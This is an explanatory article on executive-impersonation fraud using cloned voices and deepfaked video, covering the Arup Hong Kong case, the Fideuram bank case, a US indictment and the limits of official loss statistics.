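# Deepfaked video and voice impersonation of executives in high-value deals

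## What is executive impersonation fraud, and how common is it?

In executive impersonation fraud, someone poses as a company's senior officer or adviser to obtain a payment or information. Police and journalists also call it CEO fraud. Criminals ran it by email for years, and many still do. Some now add deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made with machine learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. In the best-known case, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after a video call in Hong Kong in January 2024.

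### How the fraud runs

The target usually works in the accounts department. The employee gets a message that appears to come from a superior, often the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal that has to close soon. The impersonator asks the employee to tell no one, not even colleagues, and then sends instructions to pay into a bank account that the company has never used.

In a large case made public on 5 November 2026, US prosecutors accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of defrauding companies around the world of $129 million. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in a press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the government's new name for AI. Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. Extradition requests are pending,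 so no court has tested the charges.

*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the alleged routine. A caller posing as the chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction, then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international law firm who were supposedly also working on it. Members of the group played the lawyers too, and one of them gave the wire instructions. Soall, who played most of the lawyers, kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", which he had designed to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the largest single loss was more than $11.5 million, from a British financial technology firm. A bank in Rhode Island lost $2.7 million.

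The receiving account often belongs to a money mule, a person or company that receives stolen money and passes it on. Some mules do not know the money is stolen. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes one such case. In March 2025 a property buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to an account whose owner was the victim of a different scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The city's bank was able to recall the wire because an earlier freeze had put the receiving bank on alert.

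Thieves may also convert the money to cryptocurrency because, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), such transactions are irreversible and hard to trace. An official explained in Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024* that investigators may know the number of a wallet without knowing who controls it. A thief can also run the coins through a mixer, a service that hides where they came from.

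### What a voice or a face adds to an email

Executive impersonation fraud predates voice cloning. It belongs to an older and wider category called business email compromise (BEC), in which criminals take over or imitate a business contact's email account and trick the victim into sending them money. The US Department of Justice charged nine people over email schemes against businesses that began in 2016 or earlier and brought in $3.5 million through fictitious online identities. Criminals can still steal very large sums using email alone. Asia News Network reported that a commodities company in Singapore lost S$57.2 million to an email scam in 2024. That is more than Arup lost in its video call fraud.

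Anyone can type a chief executive's name in an email, so a careful employee will want to hear the boss make the request. A voice clone, synthetic speech built from recordings to imitate a particular person, removes the doubt that would otherwise have stopped the employee. So does a face swap, video that replaces one person's face with another's while keeping the movements of the person on camera. Recordings of executives are easy to find, since they give interviews and speak in public. Palmer calls the result an evolution of business email compromise (BEC) and notes that the difference in power between the two people on the call may make an employee afraid to refuse a request they find odd.

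A fake can remove more doubt if it can answer questions. Responding to anything unexpected requires a live fake, which software generates during the call, rather than a pre-recorded fake, which is video or audio that the criminal makes beforehand and plays into the call.

### Why large deals suit it

Fraud training mostly teaches staff to notice warning signs. The Singapore Police Force, for instance, tells businesses to be wary of sudden transfer instructions and changes to a payee's bank details. Most trainers would add secrecy, haste and an unusually large amount. All of these are normal in a company acquisition.

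Buyers keep acquisitions secret because a leak can move a share price or attract a rival bid. An employee told not to discuss a deal with anyone therefore has no particular reason to be surprised, and believes it would be wrong to ask the colleague who could expose the lie. Urgency also seems normal, because deals have closing dates and missing one can be expensive. Outside lawyers run deals, so the employee would expect instructions from a stranger at a law firm. The price goes to an account that the company has never paid before, perhaps in another country. An accounts clerk who would question a $10 million invoice from a stationery supplier would not be surprised by a purchase price of that size.

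Inexperience also makes staff easier to deceive. Accounts staff who pay suppliers every month know what an ordinary invoice looks like, but few have ever handled the payment for an acquisition, so they have nothing to compare the request with. Criminals have exploited this by using cloned voices to request payment for invented acquisitions.

Real acquisitions involve many people and several layers of approval, which should make a fake one harder to pass off. The fraud succeeds when the caller persuades one employee that the deal already has the usual approvals or doesn't need them.

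### What a caller may have to prove

A caller on a screen claims to be a live human being, to be the person named, and to have authority to commit the organisation. It helps to separate these claims, because people tend to accept all three together when they recognise a voice.

According to prosecutors, the fake lawyer in the alleged US scheme was a living man who used a real lawyer's name on the call, so he would have passed a test for a live human. Even the real lawyer would have had no power to order the client's staff to pay.

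Each claim needs a different check. A liveness check tests whether a camera or microphone is capturing a living person present at that moment. An attacker can try to fool it with a presentation attack, which puts something false, such as a mask, a screen or a loudspeaker, in front of the camera or microphone. Another method is an injection attack, which feeds false video or audio into the system in place of the device's own signal. Checking identity requires a comparison with something the company already holds. In a callback, for example, the employee confirms the request by contacting the supposed sender at a number or address already on file, never one that came with the request. Authority depends on the organisation's own rules about who may approve what, and even a genuine chief executive may lack the power to release $10 million alone.

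The distinction matters even more when there is no real person to imitate. A synthetic persona is an invented person with a generated face, voice and history. Nobody can compare it with an original, and a callback only reaches whoever created the persona. Its makers can also hire a stand-in, a real person who appears, signs or receives goods under the false identity, and whose presence proves only that a live human being is involved.

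### What the official figures cover

No police force in the table below publishes a total for deepfake impersonation of executives. The available figures cover either wider categories or narrower ones that depend on what victims happened to write down.

| Source and period | What the figure covers | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | All business email compromise | 24,768 complaints | $3.05 billion |
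| FBI, 2025 | Business email compromise complaints that mention AI | 135 complaints | $30.3 million |
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints of any crime that mention AI | 22,364 complaints | $893 million |
| Singapore Police Force, January to June 2026 | All business email compromise | 262 cases | S$57.3 million |
| RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026), for Hong Kong in 2025 | Deception of every kind | 43,212 cases | HK$8.1 billion |

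The FBI defines BEC broadly enough to include scams through phone numbers and virtual meeting applications, so a faked video call that ends in a wire transfer belongs in the first row. That row also includes many other scams, such as a false email to a couple buying a house. Losses in this category were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. The 2025 increase was about 10%, while losses from all crimes reported to the center rose 26%. The totals don't show that deepfakes had transformed this kind of fraud by the end of 2025, although criminals could have changed their methods without changing the total much.

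Complaints that mention AI made up about half a percent of BEC complaints and one percent of the losses. Their average loss was roughly $224,000, against $123,000 for BEC as a whole, but there were only 135 of them, so a few large cases could account for the gap. The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, which could mean a cloned voice or an email that the victim thought a chatbot had written. It also believes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some $632 million of the $893 million comes from investment scams, which have little to do with executives' payment orders.

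In Singapore, losses from business email compromise (BEC) nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose from 156 to 262. The rise started from a low base because BEC losses had fallen significantly in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The police count impersonation of senior executives and "digital manipulation" as BEC, along with false supplier invoices and scammers who pose as bosses to ask for gift cards.

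One case may explain the jump in losses. Eftsure, which sells protection against payment fraud, reports in its *Payment Fraud Index* (2026) that a chief executive in Singapore authorised US$36.3 million (around S$46 million) in transfers over four days in April 2026, after a WhatsApp call from someone impersonating the company's chairman. That is more than the whole increase in losses, so the case could account for it if the police classed it as BEC, as their definition suggests they would. It would not explain the extra hundred or so cases.

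Hong Kong's total covers all types of deception, and the number of cases fell 2.9% in 2025. Officials have counted deepfakes separately at least once. In June 2024 the security chief, Chris Tang, told legislators there had been three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. In one, a gang used face swaps to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. But a single case can cause large losses. The city's largest fraud of any kind in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million, and the scammers used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to redirect a transfer of virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*.

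### Why surveys and growth rates are weak evidence

Surveys give a very different impression. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) cites research firm Gartner's figure of 41% of chief information security officers for such calls. *Employee Impersonations Hit 53% of Companies Last Year* (Rowe, 2026) covers a third survey, about impersonation of executives or employees, which need not involve a deepfake.

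These numbers are hard to reconcile and even harder to convert into losses. A "suspected incident" might be a single strange voicemail that someone deleted. Respondents can rarely confirm their suspicions, and people who have had a scare may be more likely to respond. Many of these surveys also come from companies that sell protection against this kind of fraud.

Growth percentages are less informative without a starting number. *Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that a speaker from the technology company BUI told a security conference that deepfake attacks had risen by more than 2,000% in three years. A 2,000% rise could be from one case to twenty-one, or from a million to twenty-one million. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, opens with a question about a study that had found a tenfold increase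 in deepfake scams in the city in a year, and Tang's count of three is from the same day.

Estimates of losses have a similar problem. Palmer quotes an estimate from Surfshark, a privacy software company, that deepfake fraud losses rose from $35 million in 2020 to over $1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher than the total losses the FBI recorded for all crimes with any mention of AI. Both figures could be right, since they may cover different countries or cases, but neither is an estimate of what criminals took by posing as executives.

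### Missing reports and missing recordings

The official counts are surely too low. AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that so much fraud goes unreported that the FBI's totals are probably a fraction of the true losses. Companies also have reason to stay silent, because a firm that reports a fake chief executive reveals to its customers, insurers and shareholders that one employee could send millions to a stranger. That employee may also fear losing his or her job.

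Even when a company reports the fraud, nobody may know whether AI generated the voice. Few companies record ordinary phone calls, so investigators often have only the victim's memory that the caller sounded like the boss. A voice clone would explain that memory, but so would a decent human mimic on a bad line if the victim expected to hear the boss. Some victims may never suspect a clone, while others may wrongly blame AI because being fooled by a perfect copy is less embarrassing. A recording, cloning software on a seized computer, or an accomplice's testimony would help settle the question.

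Parts of the US case remain unclear even after an investigation that ended in arrests. Woollacott writes that the accused allegedly used AI to imitate the "voices and/or images" of executives and lawyers. Palmer notes that the details do not establish whether the group made deepfakes of the lawyers or simply posed as them over the phone. An employee who had never heard the real lawyer speak would not have known the difference, so that part of the fraud could have been done without any software.

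## What happened in the Hong Kong video call of January 2024?

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, about a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call in which every other participant was fake. Convinced by the call, he sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to criminals before the end of the month.

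### From the first message to the police report

The employee doubted the message at first. According to the design magazine Dezeen, which cites CNN, he felt reassured once he joined the call and saw people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that some of them resembled finance staff at head office. Arup has about 18,000 staff worldwide, so an employee in Hong Kong may know the London finance team mainly from video calls. He could easily have seen the call as a way to check the message.

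The fraudsters described the call as an encrypted meeting. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of it giving investment instructions, told the employee to pay money into several accounts and left in a hurry, according to a second report in The Standard. The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers averaged about US$1.7 million. Nobody noticed the fraud until the employee contacted head office.

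Accounts differ on how much time passed between the first message and the company's enquiries. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, puts it at a week. The Standard reports a week of transfers, then another week before the employee contacted London. Police received the report on 29 January, about two weeks after the first message, which fits The Standard's version better unless Arup waited several days before going to the police.

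Police described the case to reporters on 4 February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. A spokesperson told Prakash that the fraud involved fake voices and images and had not compromised any of the firm's internal systems.

### Why police think the call was a recording

In many retellings, the employee talks with his deepfaked colleagues. For example, the introduction to *'This happens more frequently than people realize'*, the World Economic Forum's interview with Arup's chief information officer, describes the employee as "talking" to deepfakes.

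Hong Kong's security chief, Chris Tang, gave legislators a different account in a written reply on 26 June 2024. Police believed the fraudsters had pre-recorded the fake meeting, generating it from public video clips and recordings of the officer they were impersonating. The employee did not interact with them during the meeting. After telling the employee to pay, they ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further transfer instructions by instant message.

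Police had said much the same in February. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the force's cyber security bureau, told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the employee, according to an AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press. So the idea of a live conversation doesn't come from an early police statement that investigators later corrected. Chen and Hu (2024) write in *Deep sham* that the employee believed he was talking to the chief financial officer, and later that no actual interaction took place. Both could be true, since someone watching a recording may well think it is live.

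A question from the employee should have exposed the recording, so the fraudsters had to stop him from asking one. According to The Standard, they invited him to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other chance to speak. They also posed as busy executives, and Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the same bureau, pointed out that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors. A recording could leave a gap for the introduction, so the employee would feel he had spoken to the people on the screen. If he thought of a question later, he could send it by instant message, and a criminal could type the answer without needing a deepfake.

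The evidence for a recording is good but not conclusive. Both statements come from the same police force, and Tang did not tell legislators how investigators had reached their view. The hurried ending would fit a recording that had run out, but someone operating a live fake would also want to keep the call short. However, police had spoken to the employee on the call, and their statements don't mention anyone on screen answering him. On this evidence, the case does not show that criminals in January 2024 could hold a conversation through a deepfake.

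### Where the early reports disagree

It is unclear how much of the video was synthetic. Chan told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. According to the same report, the scammers based the participants on genuine past online conferences. Kong, in *'Everyone looked real'*, describes digital recreations of the participants made from publicly available footage. If Chan was right, some of the faces on the call could have been ordinary footage of the real people. That would have made the call much easier to fake, because most people in a meeting only listen, and a clip of someone listening needs very little alteration.

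Reports also differ on the number of participants. RTHK quotes Chan as saying "many", while The Standard reports four to six people besides the employee. In *Biggest Deepfake Fraud?*, by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the scammers used a scripted self-introduction, whereas The Standard reports that the employee introduced himself. Either account could fit a recording, so this disagreement matters less than it may seem.

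It is unclear whether the fraudsters dealt with anyone else at the company. RTHK describes the employee as the only real person on the call. But police also said that other employees had been told to attend, according to The Standard, and that the false chief financial officer had contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-on-one video conference. The others may never have joined, or they may have had separate calls.

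The one-on-one calls are the best reason to doubt that the fraud relied entirely on recordings. In a two-person call, an employee would expect to speak and would soon notice if the other person never responded. Tang's reply does not mention these calls, and his statement that there was no interaction refers to the group meeting. If the calls took place, the fraudsters may have used a live deepfake, or played a short clip and then blamed a bad connection. The published accounts do not include what anyone said in the calls or how long they lasted.

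### Why a group was convincing

Chan said people had assumed such scams would involve only one-on-one calls. Someone who is wary of a single caller may trust a meeting, because each person who treats the deal as normal seems to confirm what the others are saying. To keep doubting, the Arup employee would have had to suspect that all of his colleagues on the call were fake, and police in the city had never seen a case like that. A group also makes it easier to hide that the video is a recording, because a junior employee in a meeting with several senior people can stay silent for a long time without finding it strange.

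The only evidence for what changed the employee's mind is his own account, as reported by the police and the press. It is plausible, but the fraudsters also wrote to him before the call and kept sending him messages afterwards. Arup's chair, Jerome Frost, wrote in the foreword to Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that the criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images". The police statements don't mention signatures. Forged signatures suggest that the employee, or someone else who handled the payments, also saw documents that appeared to authorise them. Such documents may have helped to convince him, along with the familiar face on the call.

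### A second call in May 2024

Tang's reply also describes a smaller fraud, which began on 20 May 2024, days after newspapers around the world had named Arup. A staff member at a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of its UK head office. The two then joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The impostor told the staff member to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about US$500,000) to a local bank account.

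Police believed that the suspect had altered public videos with deepfake technology and played them during the conference, which again suggests a pre-recorded fake. However, half an hour is a long time to watch a recording without expecting a reply, and although Tang had said that the Arup call involved no interaction, he did not say so about this one. The criminal may have typed messages between clips or spoken over them. Without knowing what the staff member said and heard, we cannot infer from the call's length that the fake could hold a conversation.

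*Hong Kong police reveal small rise in number of online scams* (Lo, 2024) reports that victims of online fraud in Hong Kong lost HK$2.2 billion in the first five months of 2024, up from HK$1.61 billion in the same period of 2023. The number of reports rose by less than 1%, to 13,097. A police insider told Lo that the higher losses were partly due to the two deepfake cases, which together cost HK$204 million, about a third of the increase.

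### What Arup said afterwards

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in his interview with the World Economic Forum. He did not consider it a cyberattack in the purest sense, because the criminals had deceived people rather than broken into any systems. Arup did not know that at first, and Greig said the firm began by checking how far the attack had spread and whether it put clients, staff or their data at risk.

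Out of curiosity, Greig made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with open source software. He thought the result "wasn't particularly convincing", but he was surprised by how much he could do in so short a time. His attempt shows that people outside specialist laboratories could already fake a face live, but not that a live fake would have fooled the employee in Hong Kong.

It is also a poor guide to what a criminal gang could have achieved. Greig made one attempt in less than an hour, whereas a gang expecting to steal millions could spend weeks on practice and better equipment. But Greig was imitating himself and could film his own face whenever he liked, which made his task easier than that of the fraudsters, who had to work from whatever footage of the chief financial officer they could find.

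Arup (2024) announced with its results for the year to March 2024 that the fraud and its associated costs came to £25.4 million. The stolen HK$200 million was worth about £20 million at the time, so associated costs may account for the other £5 million or so. Arup said the fraud did not affect its financial stability. The total was a little over 1% of revenue for the year, but roughly 30% of operating profit before profit share. Frost wrote that the attack had prompted a thorough review of governance and processes.

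Arup's next accounts, for the year to March 2025, describe the incident as resolved and record no further exceptional cost, according to the trade magazine Building. "Resolved" could mean that an insurer paid, that a bank returned some of the money, or only that Arup expected no more costs, so it doesn't show that anyone recovered the HK$200 million.

### The investigation since

Police had made no arrests when they described the case in February 2024, and still had made none when Arup came forward in May. Tang told legislators in June that the investigations into the Arup case and the second call were continuing. Neither the police nor Arup appears to have announced an arrest or a recovery of the money since then.

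The US charges against Jacob Soall and two other men concern similar frauds, committed between 2024 and 2026. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars, lists a Missouri hospital system that lost US$4.8 million among the alleged victims. It cites the theft from a multinational by faked video call in early 2024 as a separate example of the same kind of fraud. Many other criminals could have used the same method, so the resemblance is not evidence that the three men were involved in the Arup fraud.

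## How have cloned voices been used to invent company acquisitions?

Criminals can convince someone that a deal exists without a fake video meeting like the one at Arup. In the four cases below, they relied mainly on phone calls, emails and messages, and the largest known payment grew from €220,000 in 2019 to €95 million in 2026. The 2019 fraud involved an ordinary supplier payment, but in each later case a fake executive described a confidential deal and a fake lawyer then seemed to confirm it.

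### A supplier payment in 2019

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a phone call from a man he believed was his boss, the head of the firm's German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within an hour. The chief executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and he paid. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, gave this account to The Wall Street Journal, which published it in *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019).

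The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had sent money to reimburse the British firm, probably to make a second payment seem harmless. Later that day they called a third time, still posing as the German executive, and asked for another payment. The chief executive noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number. He became suspicious and did not pay.

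The evidence that the criminals used AI is fairly thin. Kirsch believed they had used commercial voice software, and when he tried one such product on his own voice, he thought the copy sounded real. His test suggests that criminals could have cloned the voice in 2019 with software anyone could buy, but it doesn't rule out a good mimic with a German accent. Kirsch did not mention a recording of the calls, and he said the police investigation had ended without identifying a suspect. Euler Hermes also declined to name either company, so outsiders cannot easily check the story.

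Several officials told The Wall Street Journal that they had not heard of an earlier cybercrime in which the criminals clearly used AI. But Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, said there might have been others that victims had not reported, or in which the authorities had not detected the technology.

### The US$35 million acquisition of 2020

The best source for the next case is a court filing, the US Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021). The department needed a court order to collect bank records that the United Arab Emirates had requested, and its lawyer summarised the Emirati authorities' account of the fraud.

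On 15 January 2020 a caller who sounded like a company's director phoned one of its branch managers, claiming to be calling from headquarters. He told the manager, by phone and in emails, that the company was about to acquire another one and that a lawyer named Martin Zelner had authority to coordinate the purchase. The manager then received several emails from "Zelner", one of which included a letter of authorisation from the director. The manager transferred $35 million to several accounts, as "Zelner" requested.

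The fraudsters used a cloned voice to introduce the deal but carried out most of the fraud in writing. As far as the filing shows, the lawyer communicated only in writing. The letter gave the manager a reason to take orders from a stranger, which a careful manager might have asked for. It proved nothing, because it came from the same people as the call, but it was consistent with the call and the emails.

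According to the filing, the Emirati investigation found that the defendants had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's voice. The filing does not explain how the investigators knew this or how the company discovered the fraud. The investigators may have had better evidence than a victim's memory, since they had already identified some of the 17 or more defendants, but the American lawyer was repeating another government's conclusion and had no need to test it.

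Early reports disagree with later ones about who the victim was. *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021), an article on the technology site Unite.AI, describes a theft from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the filing at length but says the fraudsters called the company's banker. The phrase "branch manager" probably caused both errors, because most readers associate it with a bank.

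The filing supports neither version. The US Department of Justice described a "Victim Company" with its own headquarters and director, and the branch manager thought this company was making the acquisition, so he was its employee, not its banker. In 2023 the Emirati foreign ministry said the victim was a Japanese business but didn't name it, and an Emirati official implied that the fraud took place abroad. Later accounts put the branch in Hong Kong.

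The later version is almost certainly closer to the truth. Emirati prosecutors were running the investigation and would have known who the victim was, although the Emirates had some interest in placing an embarrassing crime elsewhere. The offence under investigation in Dubai was money laundering, which makes sense if the stolen money passed through the Emirates and the victim was somewhere else. The Hong Kong location is less certain than the company's nationality, because the ministry's correction mentioned only that the business was Japanese. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, combines the two versions and lists the victim as a Hong Kong bank manager.

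### Fideuram, February 2026

The largest single fraud described here was committed against a bank, Fideuram, which manages about €450 billion and is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. On 23 February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) attributes the date to a seizure decree of the Court of Milan.

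The false Messina urgently requested several bank transfers so that Intesa would not miss a financial operation abroad. He said technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly, so he needed Fideuram's money. The requested transfers totaled close to €100 million, a large sum but normal for such an operation and well within Fideuram's means, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026).

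Molesini then got a phone call from a man who seemed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. He knew Nastasi personally and recognised the voice. The real Nastasi knew nothing about the call, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then gave details of the companies and foreign accounts that were to receive the money. Molesini told Fideuram's finance director to make the transfers.

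The finance director took his instructions from the bank's real chairman, so even software that could recognise any cloned voice would have found nothing wrong. Only a check on the deal itself, or on the accounts, could have helped him.

About €95 million ($108 million) had been transferred by the time Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February, which suggests it took no more than three days. Molesini resigned on 12 March for what the bank called personal reasons. He is not under investigation, and il Giornale reports that the bank does not appear to have taken action against him. The fraud became public only in September.

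Most Italian accounts retell a single investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) provides some independent support, citing two sources of its own for the €95 million figure. Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026), which carries the Reuters story in Romanian, also reports that a senior lawyer confirmed the instruction by phone.

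Zazoom Social News' *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), a summary of a report in the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, describes a WhatsApp call with an AI-generated voice, and its headline identifies the caller as Intesa's chief executive. In fuller accounts, the person posing as the chief executive, Messina, only sent written messages, and the cloned voice was the lawyer's. The fuller version is more believable because several reports give it in detail, but none explains how investigators established that the voice was synthetic.

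Milan prosecutors are investigating at least two similar frauds. In May 2026 criminals allegedly deceived a manager at another bank into authorising about €24 million in transfers, and a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Both investigations involve cloned voices, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), but prosecutors have not linked the cases to each other or to the Fideuram case. La Stampa identifies the other victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank.

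### The indictment in New York

US prosecutors accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of running a $129 million fraud scheme from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026).

The group targeted thousands of companies, according to the Associated Press story *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (ABC News, 2026). An employee would receive an email that appeared to be from the chief executive, then a phone or video call in which the group allegedly used AI to copy the executive's voice and sometimes face. Prosecutors say a fake lawyer, usually Soall using his "Lawyer Call" script, then took over.

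In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment firm got a message that seemed to come from the chief executive and began, "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." The companies involved supposedly required a non-disclosure agreement. The employee contacted the false lawyer and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment. Edelson (2026) describes the attempt in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* and also reports that the group sometimes sent its messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. Companies use these services for real contracts, so a request sent through one may look more official than an email.

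Prosecutors itemised six losses:

| Victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. At their average of $5.3 million, it would take about 24 victims to reach $129 million. The true number of victims could be much higher if prosecutors picked out the largest losses. But even a hundred victims would be only a few percent of the companies targeted, so most employees who were approached either ignored it or stopped before sending any money. The fakes didn't have to convince everyone because the group could try thousands of companies.

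The three men are still awaiting extradition. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which could not tell whether Hazan had a lawyer. Each man faces seven counts, covering wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). Prosecutors did not name the software in their announcement, or explain how the group used it or how the six companies found out.

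This scheme resembles the Fideuram case. Both used a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer and sent money to China and Portugal, and the alleged scheme ended in the month Fideuram paid. Milan prosecutors are investigating an Israeli suspect, and two of the three defendants in New York are Israeli. The Milan suspect is 48 and the defendants are 41, 42 and 54, so he is not one of them. He could have worked with them, but no prosecutor appears to have alleged it.

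### Why the fraudsters add a lawyer

A fake chief executive has authority but is risky to play for long, because the employee may know the real one and might ask about a colleague or mention last week's meeting. A fake outside lawyer can take over before that happens. Few employees know the lawyer's voice, and they wouldn't expect the lawyer to know about life inside the company. The lawyer would also naturally discuss account numbers and deadlines, which a chief executive would normally leave to someone else.

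The lawyer also seems to provide a second opinion. In the alleged US scheme, the employee contacted the lawyer and so may have felt that they were checking the story. But the employee must have used contact details that came from the fraudsters, because the law firm's real number would have led to the real firm. The lawyer's agreement was not independent evidence, because the same group played both the lawyer and the executive. Calling back on a number already on file would have avoided this.

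In the Fideuram case, the fraudsters reversed the usual arrangement by impersonating the chief executive, Messina, in text and cloning the voice of the lawyer, Nastasi, which Molesini would recognise. Molesini knew both men, so a clone of either voice might have persuaded him. The fraudsters may have thought he spoke to Messina too often for a clone to be safe, or they may have had better recordings of Nastasi.

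The non-disclosure agreement in New York enforced secrecy more strongly than a script could, because an employee who has signed one may believe that asking a colleague would breach the contract. Secrecy is still limited, because somebody has to send the money. At the New York firm, the payment had to go through the operations department, where staff had not spent days talking to the false lawyer. At Fideuram, the finance director also learned of the deal, but from a chairman who believed it was real.

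Seniority did not protect the victims in 2019 and at Fideuram, who were a chief executive and a chairman. They could order a large payment with fewer people to question it, and they had a boss or a peer whose request would seem normal. Training given only to the accounts department would have missed them both.

### What people did and what software did

Software may have supplied the voices, but nothing published about these cases shows that the fraud itself was automated. Someone had to choose the target, invent the deal, write the emails and open the accounts. Soall's alleged script was on paper. The 2020 case had at least 17 known and unknown defendants, although many of them may only have moved money.

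It is less clear who or what spoke on the calls. *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* argues that the criminals in both early cases must have altered their voices live, since a phone conversation is interactive. That is a reasonable guess for the 2019 case, because The Wall Street Journal mentions that the victim asked questions, which someone or something had to answer. The newspaper could not establish whether the attackers used bots to answer them. The filing in the 2020 case summarises what the caller told the manager but does not show whether the manager asked anything, so a short recorded message followed by emails might have been enough.

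None of the deceptions lasted long. The British executive paid within hours and was suspicious by the end of the day. The branch manager received his first call on 15 January 2020, and some of the money had reached the United States by 22 January. Fideuram's transfers were over within three days. The New York scheme allegedly went on for more than a year and a half by moving from one company to the next, but no account of it describes a fake executive who stayed in contact with the same employee for months.

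The victims also had very little to negotiate, because the fraudsters had already fixed the price and the accounts and needed quick agreement. In a real acquisition, the buyer would want to see the target company's books, and the seller would have questions of its own. The fraudsters avoided that stage by telling victims that other people had already dealt with it.

In the cases where we know how the fraud was discovered, nobody caught it by noticing that a voice sounded wrong. The British executive noticed a missing payment and a foreign number. Fideuram's controls reacted to transfers, and the New York firm's operations staff stopped one. This doesn't prove that the clones were perfect, because people who heard something odd and hung up would not appear in a list of successful frauds. There may have been many such people at the thousands of companies that the New York group allegedly approached.

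Other large Italian companies had lost money to deception before Fideuram. Il Giornale lists thefts of €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont and €5.5 million from the gaming company Sisal, and treats the cloned voice as what sets the Fideuram case apart.

### Where the money went

The fraudsters spread the money across several countries, and most of it seems to have moved faster than the police.

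| Case | Paid | Known route | Known recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | €220,000 | Hungary, then Mexico and other places | None reported, but the insurer paid the claim in full |
| False acquisition, 2020 | $35 million | Several countries, with about $416,000 traced to the United States | None reported |
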